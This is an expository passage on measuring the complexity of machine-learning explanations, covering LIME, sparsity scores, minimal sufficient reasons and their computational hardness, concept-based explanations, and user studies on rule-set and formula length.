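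Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried effective complexity on a network that sorts news items by topic. They explained its output for one item with three attribution methods, each of which gave 25 words a nonzero score. The explanations were equally complex by counting, but their effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6. The researchers then kept only that number of words from each explanation and replaced the rest of the text with random words. The network assigned the original topic in 77%, 75% and 76% of the altered texts, so the six words from the third method preserved the topic about as well as the 17 from the first.

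The six-word explanation came from integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature as the input changes from a neutral baseline to its actual value. The method found a good group of words, but its ranking of individual words poorly matched their separate importance. A reader could therefore rely on it to learn which words together settle the topic, but not how much any one word mattered.

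Effective complexity also partly measures fidelity, because a method that ranks the features badly needs more of them to keep the output steady. It is based on the average error, so it doesn't guarantee that the output never changes.

### LIME's objective

The measures so far apply to finished explanations. LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, includes complexity in the construction of the explanation. To explain one output, it makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture. It runs the network on each copy and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it fits a surrogate, usually a short linear formula with a weight for each word or patch. LIME selects the surrogate *g* that minimises

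*L*(*f*, *g*, π<sub>*x*</sub>) + Ω(*g*)

The first term measures how much *g* disagrees with the network *f* on inputs near *x*, where π<sub>*x*</sub> weights each input by its resemblance to *x*. The second term, Ω(*g*), is the complexity of the surrogate, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear formula.

This sum has the same form as the MDL sum, but MDL counts both terms in bits, while LIME's terms have no common unit. Someone must therefore decide how much an extra feature has to reduce disagreement to justify including it. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this decision by capping the number of features. They set Ω to zero for any formula with at most *K* features and to infinity for any longer one. They write that *K* could be "as big as the user can handle", but they keep it constant in their experiments and leave other values to future work. To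 explain how a network labelled a photograph, they set *K* to 10 patches.

The formula thus represents the user by a single number, *K*, which the researcher picks by hand. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that specialists may be able to interpret a small network of probabilities, while lay people may prefer a few weighted features. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for describing explanation methods, likewise recommends stating what background knowledge an explanation requires and whether its size can vary with the audience, for instance between doctors and patients. Neither work gives a procedure for finding the right *K* for a given reader.

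A fixed cap also ignores how many features the network uses. If LIME keeps only one feature plus a constant for each of the two loan networks, and all 16 combinations of facts count equally, the average squared disagreement is 0.0075 for the network that relies mostly on income and about 0.047 for the network with equal weights, more than six times as much. Both explanations name one feature, so the reader can't tell from their length that the second is much less accurate.

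If LIME applied a penalty for each feature instead of capping the number of features, its explanations would be longer where the network's behaviour required it. At a penalty of 0.01, LIME would keep only income in the first formula, because dropping a minor feature adds just 0.0025 to the disagreement. It would keep all four features in the second formula, because dropping any of them adds about 0.016. The size of the penalty would still be a guess about the reader.

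A short list of features cannot describe every simple behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a network that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A person can state that rule in one sentence, but the presence or absence of particular patches does not express it, because the tone covers the whole picture.

### A picture that is nearly all forest

The same problem arises in aerial and satellite pictures. In ordinary photographs, an object such as a dog occupies part of the frame and has a few distinctive parts, so a good heatmap often has a few bright patches. A picture of land from above may show only forest. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested ten measures of explanation quality on such pictures, including entropy and the Gini index.

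Klotz and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "forest" in which trees cover nearly everything. They explained the network's output with two methods. Occlusion, which blanks out one region at a time, produced a heatmap that highlights the forest evenly, with a Gini index of 0.08. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network's layers, produced a heatmap concentrated on a small area, with a Gini index of 0.47. They judge the even heatmap accurate and easy to interpret and the compact one misleading, although the compact one is much simpler by the Gini index.

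The index of 0.08 is lower than that of random noise. If every pixel received a random score between 0 and 1, the Gini index would be about 0.33, so by this measure the noise would be simpler than an evenly lit forest. Measuring simplicity by compressed file size would reverse the order.

This is one picture, and the researchers themselves judged the even heatmap to be accurate. They occluded squares of 50 by 50 pixels, while pictures from this collection measure only 120 by 120, so the size of the square may explain some of the evenness. Occlusion can also mislead when a single type of land fills the picture. In another example, blacking out part of a field raised the network's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. The forest network may have relied on a small area, but finding out requires tests on the network, not just a sparsity score.

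Klotz and colleagues also checked whether each measure stayed stable under slight noise and changed under noise strong enough to alter the network's output. On a scale where 1 is ideal, entropy averaged 0.63 and the Gini index 0.57, while the ten measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. Both complexity measures did badly on the second part, changing too little when the output changed.

As the forest example illustrates, counting, entropy and the Gini index measure how complex an explanation is without accounting for how complex the network's behaviour is. If a network relies equally on a thousand features, a correct attribution must be spread across all of them. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this when they call an attribution with equal scores complex "even if it is faithful". Occam's razor applies only when two explanations do equally well, which these measures cannot establish.

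An attribution can also become sparser because the network itself has changed. Chalasani and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network learns from examples altered slightly to mislead it. They proved that, in one-layer networks, this training tends to push the weights of weakly relevant features towards zero. The sparser attribution is then accurate, because the network depends on fewer features. Attributions also became sparser in their experiments with deep networks. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index rose by 0.08 and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the index rose by 0.06 and accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

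In other cases, the attribution method has left something out. *GANMEX* (2020) studied explanations of why a network chose one category over another similar one, and treated a high Gini index as a sign of correctness, because only the distinguishing features should stand out. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero scored about as well as the best methods, but the researchers suspected that this was partly because it hid key features. It can do so because its formula multiplies each score by the difference between the feature and its baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero, however much the network relies on it.

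### Scores as stand-ins for readers

Measures of this kind are common. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose automatic ways to evaluate explanations, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Measures of an explanation's size formed the third-largest group, with 51 publications. The review counts original proposals, so it does not show how often researchers use each measure. It classes size measures as fully independent of the network. Dembinsky and colleagues regard parsimony scores as useful proxies that save the cost of studies with people, but not as a replacement for finding out whether an explanation helps anyone. They also note that few measures come with a threshold for a good result. For example, nobody has established whether an entropy of 1.36 bits, though lower than 2, is low enough.

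Researchers still relied on these proxies in 2026. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses entropy on the grounds that people can process only a limited amount of information at once. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on networks that process documents such as forms and receipts. Its 17 measures include effective complexity, entropy, the Gini index and the share of features above a threshold. Of these four, only effective complexity requires running the network.

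Before computing most of the measures, Saifullah and colleagues combined the scores for parts of words into scores for whole words, and those for pixels into scores for patches. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a perfectly even attribution over them has an entropy of about 17.2 bits. Over patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the same attribution has only 196 scores and an entropy of about 7.6 bits. Without this grouping, methods that work with whole patches from the start would look simpler than methods that score every pixel. Saifullah and colleagues grouped the features partly to make the comparison fair.

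Even so, most of the 13 methods were statistically indistinguishable on the Gini index. Occlusion ranked among the simplest methods across the complexity measures. But in all three of Klotz and colleagues' collections of land pictures, it had the lowest average Gini index of the five methods they compared. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that occlusion is the most faithful and interpretable method overall, but they judge interpretability by computed scores, not by what readers did with the explanations.

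In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) use only entropy and the Gini index to measure the complexity of explanations for networks that detect hate speech, but they also measure fidelity. Two versions of a network for Portuguese comments had almost the same Gini index, 0.989 and 0.979, so both explanations concentrated on very few words. When the researchers kept only the highlighted words, the first network's confidence in its answer fell by 0.29 on average, so its explanation had left out much of what the network used, despite its slightly better sparsity score. The second network's confidence rose by 0.04.

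## The smallest set of inputs or concepts that fixes a prediction

Effective complexity counts the features that must keep their values for the output to stay steady on average. A sufficient reason is a stricter notion, a set of input features that, when held fixed, keeps the output the same whatever the other features are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a journal whose software accepts or rejects papers. The editor tells an author that their paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the software rejects every such paper regardless of content.

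The whole input is always a sufficient reason for a prediction, because no features are left to vary, but it is useless as an explanation. Barceló and colleagues argue that a sufficient reason is more informative the fewer features it has. There are two ways to define the shortest sufficient reason, and they can give different answers.

### Two kinds of minimality

Consider a single unit with four yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 when

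2*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 3

Suppose the unit decides on loans and an output of 1 means refusal. Input *a* is low income, *b* is missed payments, *c* is a recent change of address and *d* is a short time in the current job. All four hold for one applicant, so the sum is 5 and the unit refuses the loan.

If *b*, *c* and *d* stay at 1, the sum is at least 3 even when *a* changes to 0, so {*b*, *c*, *d*} is a sufficient reason. If any of the three could also change, the sum could fall to 2, so none can be dropped from the set. The set {*a*, *b*} is also sufficient, since 2 + 1 = 3. It is the smallest possible size, because no single feature is sufficient.

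*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls an explanation subset-minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, and cardinally minimal if no other explanation has fewer features. The sets {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *d*} are minimal in both senses, while {*b*, *c*, *d*} is only subset-minimal.

A common way to shorten a sufficient reason is to start with all the features and test them one at a time, deleting each one if the rest are still sufficient. If the procedure tests *a* first, it deletes *a*, because *b*, *c* and *d* add up to 3. It then has to keep all three and stops at the larger set, {*b*, *c*, *d*}. If it tests *b* first and then *c*, it deletes both and stops at {*a*, *d*}. With a random order, it tests *a* first and ends at the larger set a quarter of the time.

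The gap can be much wider. If one input has weight 99, a hundred others have weight 1 each, and the threshold is 100, then the heavy input and any one of the others form a sufficient reason. A procedure that deletes the heavy input first must keep all hundred of the others.

The bank could truthfully give the applicant either the two-feature or the three-feature reason. The three-feature reason leaves out low income, which has the most weight, so an applicant might wrongly conclude that income had no influence. The applicant could not learn from either reason how to get the loan. Clearing the missed payments alone would lower the sum to 4, and a higher income alone would lower it to 3, so the unit's output would still be a refusal.

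To learn what would change the decision, the applicant needs a contrastive reason, which is a set of features whose change can alter the output. In this example, the minimal contrastive reasons happen to be the same four sets, so a higher income and no missed payments would together be enough to change it.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Barceló and colleagues studied how much computation such questions require for perceptrons, decision diagrams and networks with several layers, all with yes-or-no inputs. A perceptron is a single unit like the one above. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches can rejoin.

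| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Is this particular set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most *k* features change the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |

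A computer can solve a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For a problem in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but finding one may take extremely long. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. For a problem in coNP, a computer can quickly check evidence that the answer is no. For example, one case in which the output changes proves that a set is not sufficient. Researchers believe that no fast method can even check a proposed solution to the hardest problems in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>.

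The smallest set is easy to find for a perceptron because its features contribute separately to the output. A computer ranks the features by how much each supports the output, takes the top *k* and checks whether the output stays the same when the rest take their worst values. In the loan example, *a* alone does not fix the output but *a* and *b* together do, so the smallest set has two features.

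The result for decision diagrams holds even for decision trees, which a reader can follow question by question. The answers along an input's path through the tree always form a sufficient reason, but it is hard to find out whether a much shorter one exists.

Finding the smallest set is harder still for a multilayer network, because both searching for a set and checking it are difficult. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible sets. Checking one set of ten features by brute force means running the network on about a million combinations of the other 20. Deleting features one at a time needs only 30 checks, so many methods find a subset-minimal reason instead of the smallest one, although each check can still be hard.

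These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. Barceló and colleagues also do not equate computational difficulty with difficulty for a person. A two-feature reason is equally easy to read however long it took to find.

### Approximate and trained-in reasons

Accepting a nearly smallest set does not remove the difficulty. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three kinds of sufficient reason by how the features outside the set may vary. For a baseline reason, the prediction must stay the same when those features are replaced with fixed values, such as black pixels. For a robust reason, it must stay the same for any values within a certain distance of the originals. For a probabilistic reason, it must stay the same with at least a given probability when the values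 are drawn at random.

For networks with *n* features, they proved that it is computationally hard to guarantee finding a robust reason whose size is within a factor of slightly less than √*n* of the smallest. For the other two kinds of reason, the factor is slightly less than *n*. Listing every feature gives a reason at most *n* times as long as the smallest, so for these kinds a fast method can guarantee almost nothing better in the worst case.

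They therefore trained networks to produce short reasons along with their predictions. Such a network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features above a threshold form the reason. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the other features replaced. The training procedure minimises

prediction error + λ × change in the prediction + ξ × size of the reason

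Without the last term, the reasons would tend to grow, because a larger set is more likely to be sufficient. As with LIME's penalty, a designer has to choose the weights λ and ξ. On image and language tasks, the networks produced short, faithful reasons much faster than methods that search for reasons after training, with comparable accuracy. The training rewards sufficiency and brevity but does not guarantee them, and the method cannot explain an existing network without retraining it.

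Another problem is that strict reasons can be very long, which probabilistic reasons address. In the loan example, suppose coin tosses decide the features outside the set. Low income alone then leads to refusal in 7 of 8 cases, because the sum falls short only if the other three features are all 0. If the bank accepts a probability of 80%, it can give one feature instead of two, although low income is not enough for refusal in the eighth case.

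This tolerance complicates the search. A second applicant might differ from the first only in having been in the same job for a long time. Fixing low income again preserves the refusal in 7 of 8 cases. Also fixing the long time in the job lowers the share to 3 of 4, because that fact helps the applicant. Adding a feature can thus make a probabilistic reason worse, and deleting features one at a time may miss a shorter set that works.

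Bassan and colleagues (2026) proved that for a single prediction, no fast method can guarantee a probabilistic reason within any bounded factor of the smallest size, even under very simple assumptions. The problem is easier for a global reason, a set of features that preserves the output on average over many inputs. Adding a feature never makes the set worse at preserving the output on average, and for a fixed collection of data, fast methods can come within a constant factor of the smallest set. A bank could therefore more easily get a guaranteed short list of the features that matter across its past applicants than a guaranteed short reason for one refusal.

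### Concepts in place of pixels

A minimal sufficient reason made of pixels may mean little to a viewer. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". Its abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. Its contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

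The method works on the list of numbers that a network computes from a picture just before assigning a label. The researchers locate concepts in these numbers using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns phrases such as "a photo of a harbour" into a direction in its own space of numbers, and a linear formula translates between that space and the network's. A concept's strength is how closely the picture's numbers point in its direction, and it can be negative. To erase a concept, the method adjusts the numbers until the concept's strength is zero, and the network's last stage then assigns a label based on the adjusted numbers.

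Canizales and colleagues applied this to five image classifiers, using vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts and two collections of pictures, one of animals and vehicles and the other of land seen from a satellite. They assumed that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label, so that each set could be checked in a single run. When they tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, the original prediction held in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the network and the group of pictures. The abductive explanations are therefore closer to probabilistic reasons than to strict ones.

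A single picture can have many abductive explanations, so minimality alone does not determine which one a reader should see. For photographs that one network correctly labelled as cars, one search procedure found an average of about 43 explanations per picture. Another procedure, which also tried explanations found for other pictures, raised the average to about 548. With a different way of erasing concepts, the two averages were about 32 and 92. For satellite pictures of lakes that another network mistook for pasture, the average exceeded 10,000.

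Canizales and colleagues rank the explanations by coverage, the share of pictures in a group that an explanation applies to. In most groups, ten or fewer explanations together covered every picture. Explanations with one or two concepts generally had higher coverage than longer ones, which the researchers connect with Occam's razor.

Part of this pattern may arise because there are many more possible long explanations than short ones. A vocabulary of 300 concepts allows 300 explanations with one concept, 44,850 with two and about 4.5 million with three. Two explanations that differ by a single concept count as separate, so each longer explanation is likely to cover less.

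An explanation with high coverage can also be unclear. For one network, the concept "modest" alone was sufficient in 96% of the pictures correctly labelled as annual crops. The explanation is a single concept, but few readers would learn anything from it. The odd concept may come from the translation to CLIP's space, which the researchers found worked less well for networks of this type. They also point out that an analyst can choose a vocabulary to suit the audience, such as everyday words for pupils or clinical terms for melanoma specialists.

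A concept's familiar name can mislead readers about what the concept refers to. The researchers used an image generator to remove the objects named in contrastive explanations, such as the sea and the freight from pictures of ships. If "sea" referred to the visible water, the label should have changed, but 96% of the edited pictures kept their labels. The networks still represented the concepts, probably because they computed them from the rest of the picture.

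### How many concepts people can use

Most of the explanations, weighted by coverage, had eight concepts or fewer. Canizales and colleagues consider this short enough for people, based on an experiment in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). They report that the experiment found an upper limit of 32 concepts, a common preference for fewer than 16, and the highest accuracy with eight.

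Ramaswamy and colleagues studied explanations that add up weighted concepts. For example, a bed in the picture might add 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom", while a coffee table might subtract 1.5. Existing methods used vocabularies of about 100 to 1,200 concepts, and the researchers wanted to know how many concepts people could handle.

They recruited 125 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On average, the participants rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 out of 5, between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Fifty received explanations with 32 concepts, 25 received explanations with 16, and 25 received explanations with eight. The remaining 25 received ten example pictures for each label instead of concepts.

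Participants given concept explanations looked at a photograph of a scene and ticked the concepts they saw in it. Their ticks updated the on-screen scores of four possible labels, and they chose the label they thought the network had given. Those given eight or 16 concepts did this for ten photographs, but those given 32 did only five because ten took too long. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the network's label the highest score, so wrong answers could not be due to faulty explanations.

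| Explanation | Concepts present that participants recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions of the network's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column counts the label with the highest score after a participant's ticks. Guessing at random would give 25%.

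With more concepts, participants took longer and overlooked a larger share of what was in the photograph. They spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept with eight and 1.4 seconds with 32, so haste may explain some of the oversights. Accuracy barely changed. It was highest with eight concepts, but only 1.2 percentage points higher than with 32, and individual participants' scores typically varied by more than 20 points around the average. With example pictures, participants were almost as accurate and took less time.

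In the second part of the study, participants saw a chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts gave the network's actual label, then chose the length they preferred. Longer explanations gave that label more often. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice at 33%, followed by eight at 28% and 32 at 21%. Another 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for four. One participant wrote "the lesser, the better", while another chose 32 because it was the most correct option.

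Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts and describe 32 as an upper bound. Participants' preferences support this as advice for similar users, but the experiment did not find how many concepts make an explanation unusable. Accuracy on the prediction task held up with 32 concepts, and nobody attempted the task with 64. The researchers expect a developer looking for a fault may accept a longer explanation for the sake of correctness.

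The figures also do not transfer directly to sufficient reasons. With a weighted sum, a reader has to check every concept and combine the scores, although the screen combined them for the participants. A sufficient reason only requires the reader to confirm that everything on the list holds. Thirty-two items might be easier to handle in that form, but this study did not test it.

### When the smallest reason is too long

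Some decisions have no short sufficient reason. Suppose a network refuses a loan when at least 50 of 99 yes-or-no facts count against the applicant. If all 99 do, every minimal sufficient reason contains exactly 50 facts, so a better search cannot find a shorter one. There are about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> such reasons, and the network's behaviour gives no grounds for choosing one over another.

If the bank lists fewer than 50 facts, the list no longer guarantees refusal. If coin tosses decide the remaining facts, the bank refuses in about 80% of cases with a list of eight facts, about 96% with 16 and more than 99.9% with 32, compared with 50% with no list. A list of 32 is therefore nearly as useful as the full 50 to someone who only wants to know what usually happens. This assumes that the facts are as independent as coin tosses, which facts about real applicants rarely are.

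Someone who needs certainty loses it if even one fact is left out. The 32 listed facts supposedly explain a refusal, but an applicant with only those facts would get the loan. Bassan and colleagues consider strict sufficiency essential in safety-critical systems. In such systems, one exception like this could matter more than thousands of ordinary cases.

The bank could also change the form of the explanation and say, "The network refuses anyone with at least 50 of these 99 facts against them." This is a single sentence and exactly true, but to apply it, the applicant needs the list of 99 facts and has to count how many are against them.

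## Experiments that vary the length of an explanation

A rule can fit into one sentence and still be slow to apply, for example if an applicant has to check 99 facts. Counting the words, features or concepts in an explanation is therefore not enough to tell how hard it is to use. Several groups of researchers have tested this by giving people longer and shorter explanations and recording how fast the people worked, how often they were right and what they came to believe about the system.

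### Extracted rules and the number seven

Rule sets suit such experiments because an experimenter can lengthen or shorten them a line at a time. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, note that engineers can fit a rule set to a neural network's behaviour around a particular input, much as LIME fits a short formula. The loan unit from the previous section, which refuses when 2*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 3, is simple enough for four rules to reproduce it exactly:

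- low income and missed payments: refuse
- low income and a recent change of address: refuse
- low income and a short time in the current job: refuse
- missed payments, a recent change of address and a short time in the current job: refuse

Anyone not covered by a rule gets the loan. A designer could merge the first three rules into one line, "low income and any of the other three facts", without changing any decision. The designer could also keep only "low income: refuse", which agrees with the unit on 14 of the 16 possible applicants. Whether four lines are "small enough" depends partly on the reader, so it helps to know how much harder each extra line makes the list to use.

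Lage and colleagues mention a well-known reason to expect some limit, which is that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. The idea comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), but much of that paper is about a different ability, judging a single quantity. In one experiment, listeners had to identify tones. They never confused two or three tones but often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones there were, listeners could sort them into only about six classes without error. The limit was about five classes for loudness, four for saltiness and between 10 and 15 for the position of a pointer on a line. The average over all the quantities was about 6.5 classes.

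Miller applied this number only to judgements of one dimension. People can recognise hundreds of faces, which differ in many ways at once, and some musicians can name 50 or 60 pitches. Immediate memory has a separate limit of about seven digits, though Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was only a coincidence. He argued that people stretch the memory limit by grouping items into chunks. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

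None of this gives a maximum length for a written explanation. Readers can look back at a written rule set instead of memorising it. The memory limit also applies to chunks, and how much fits into a chunk depends on what the reader already knows, so the nine letters are three chunks only for someone who has heard of the three agencies.

### Rules about the tastes of aliens

Lage and colleagues wanted to find out which kinds of complexity make a rule set hard to use. To keep prior knowledge out of it, they invented two settings. In one, a machine-learning system had supposedly learned what various aliens like to eat, and in the other, which medicines suit their symptoms. In fact the researchers wrote all the rules by hand. Here is one of their rule sets, slightly reworded:

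| Situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| The alien is calm, or it is nodding and the weather is sunny | Spices, or vegetables with grains |
| The weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or the alien is calm | Dairy or vegetables |

Suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy on a sunny day. The first line applies and the second does not. Participants had three kinds of task:

- In a simulation task, they would work out a recommendation themselves, such as spices.
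- In a verification task, they would see that the system had recommended spices and say whether the rules agreed.
- In a counterfactual task, they would say whether spices would still suit the alien if one fact changed. If the weather turned rainy, the second line would apply instead, and spices would no longer do.

The researchers varied this basic form in four ways. They used 2, 5 or 10 lines and put 2 or 5 terms into each recommendation. They also varied how many times a condition appeared, from 2 to 5. In the example, "calm" appears in both lines, so a reader given a calm alien has to consider both lines.

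The fourth variation was the number of cognitive chunks (one, three or five), which are groups of conditions that a reader handles as one idea. Each chunk was either given a name or had its conditions written out wherever they were needed. In an example from an earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), one line defines "windy" as checking the news or coughing. If an alien is coughing at the weekend, the reader must first conclude that it is windy, then find the line about windy weekends. Without the name, that line would say "checking the news or coughing" instead of "windy".

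Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments. They analysed the answers of only 367, because most of the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore come from people who could already do the tasks reasonably well. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

### What slowed readers down

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. It includes the 2018 study, which recruited 600 people, analysed data from 452 of them and used only verification tasks. A dagger marks effects that were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

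| Change to the rule set | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0† | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| One more term in a recommendation | 1.6† | 2.4 | 1.3† | 1.7† |
| One more chunk | 5.9 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 | 15.3 | 11.8 |
| One more appearance of a condition | 0.9† | 1.9† | 2.4 | 2.1† |

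(The text of the 2019 paper places the significant effects of lines and terms in the recipes, but the probabilities in its table place them in the medicines, as here.)

In the 2019 study, going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds. A designer who counts only lines would miss most of this added time. Repeating a condition added little time, although researchers who build rule sets have worked to avoid overlap between lines. Lage and colleagues suggest focusing instead on length and on how the rules introduce new concepts.

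Lines and chunks are not quite comparable, because a reader can scan ten lines for the one that applies and skip the rest, whereas the researchers wrote the questions so that answering them required every chunk. Chunks may slow readers down partly because readers can't skip them. If so, a long rule set could be fairly quick to use for a single case but slow for someone who has to check all of it, such as an auditor.

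Longer rule sets did not make people reliably less accurate. In the 2019 study, none of the four variations had a significant effect on the share of correct answers. The 2018 study found two small effects, both for medicines. People made more mistakes with more lines and fewer with more chunks. Narayanan and colleagues think that some kinds of difficulty may make people think more slowly and carefully.

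The instructions probably also matter. Participants could take as long as they liked, so harder rule sets made them slower rather than less accurate. In pilot studies, when Lage and colleagues set a time limit or asked for quick answers, accuracy was much lower. A long explanation could therefore cause a driver who may have to take the wheel to make mistakes, while an accident investigator would just take longer to work through it.

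Participants also rated how hard each explanation was to use, and they generally rated the ones that took longer as harder. But Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, which may be why they disliked the slower explanations.

Naming the chunks slowed people down by 8 to 15 seconds. Both groups of researchers had expected names to help, because a group of conditions can then be written out once and referred to briefly. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers had to combine two lines instead of reading one, and that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. They also wonder whether the familiarity of the concept matters. It may matter a great deal, because "windy" is a strange name for coughing or checking the news, and a reader has to learn it from scratch. CIA works as a chunk because the reader already knows it. A loan officer who already thinks in terms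 of "ratio of debt to income" might well be faster with the name than with the sum written out, but these experiments did not test familiar names.

### Apartment prices from two features or eight

Being able to use an explanation is not the same as making better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both in four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear formula, the same form of explanation that LIME usually produces. One version used only two features:

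price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This formula gives a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet. The other version kept its numbers and added six features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two were almost equally accurate. Some participants saw the formula, others saw only which features it used and what price it gave, and another group had no formula at all.

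In the first experiment, 1,250 people worked through ten practice apartments and twelve test apartments. For each test apartment, those who had a formula first guessed what price the formula would give (a simulation task), then saw that price and gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. The researchers had chosen the apartments so that both formulas gave the same price, to the nearest $100,000, for all but one.

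People who saw the two-feature formula predicted its output best. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even though it was exact. They did worse than people who saw no formula and had to go by the examples. That makes sense if they were doing the sum in their heads, since eight multiplications leave more room for error than two.

But the short visible formula did not lead to better estimates. On ordinary apartments the formulas were more accurate than the participants, who would have done better, on average, to accept the formulas' prices. People with the two-feature visible formula said they were more confident in it than people with the eight-feature hidden one were in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they strayed from its prices just as far. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

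### Who noticed the mistakes

The last two test apartments were odd. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula values it at about $1.5 million, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however many bedrooms there are. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the $350,000 was visible to them. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

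In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a formula, and seeing it was no longer a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered that participants' guesses of the formula's output might have influenced their price estimates. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess while they estimated the price, and those who understood the formula had guessed high.

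The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, so this second explanation could not apply. Some of the 800 participants saw a message in red saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the formula corrected the price less, as before. With it, the groups did not differ significantly, and people corrected the price more overall.

The researchers call the problem information overload. If they are right, even a short formula can overload people, because everyone in the fourth experiment had the two-feature version, which contains three numbers. Shortening it further would hardly have helped. The first two experiments also found no strong effect of the number of features on how well people caught the mistake. People did better when they were given a sentence about the apartment or had thought about the apartment first.

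### A music recommender with parts left out

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving out parts of the system or by describing a part as simpler than it is. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish the two, calling an explanation sound if its description of the system is true, and complete if it covers the whole system. An explanation lacks fidelity if it is unsound or incomplete.

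They built a music recommender that worked in two stages. It first found the 15 people, among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, whose taste in artists was closest to the participant's, and took 20 artists from their listening. It then picked songs by these artists with 100 decision trees, which voted on features such as loudness, tempo and energy. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs each, with explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. There were four versions of the explanation:

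| Soundness | Completeness | Why this song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One tree fitted to imitate the 100 | 10 | No |
| High | Low | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | A tree with a single feature, fitted to imitate the 100 | 15 | Yes |

The imitation trees are surrogates, of the kind that a researcher could also fit to a network.

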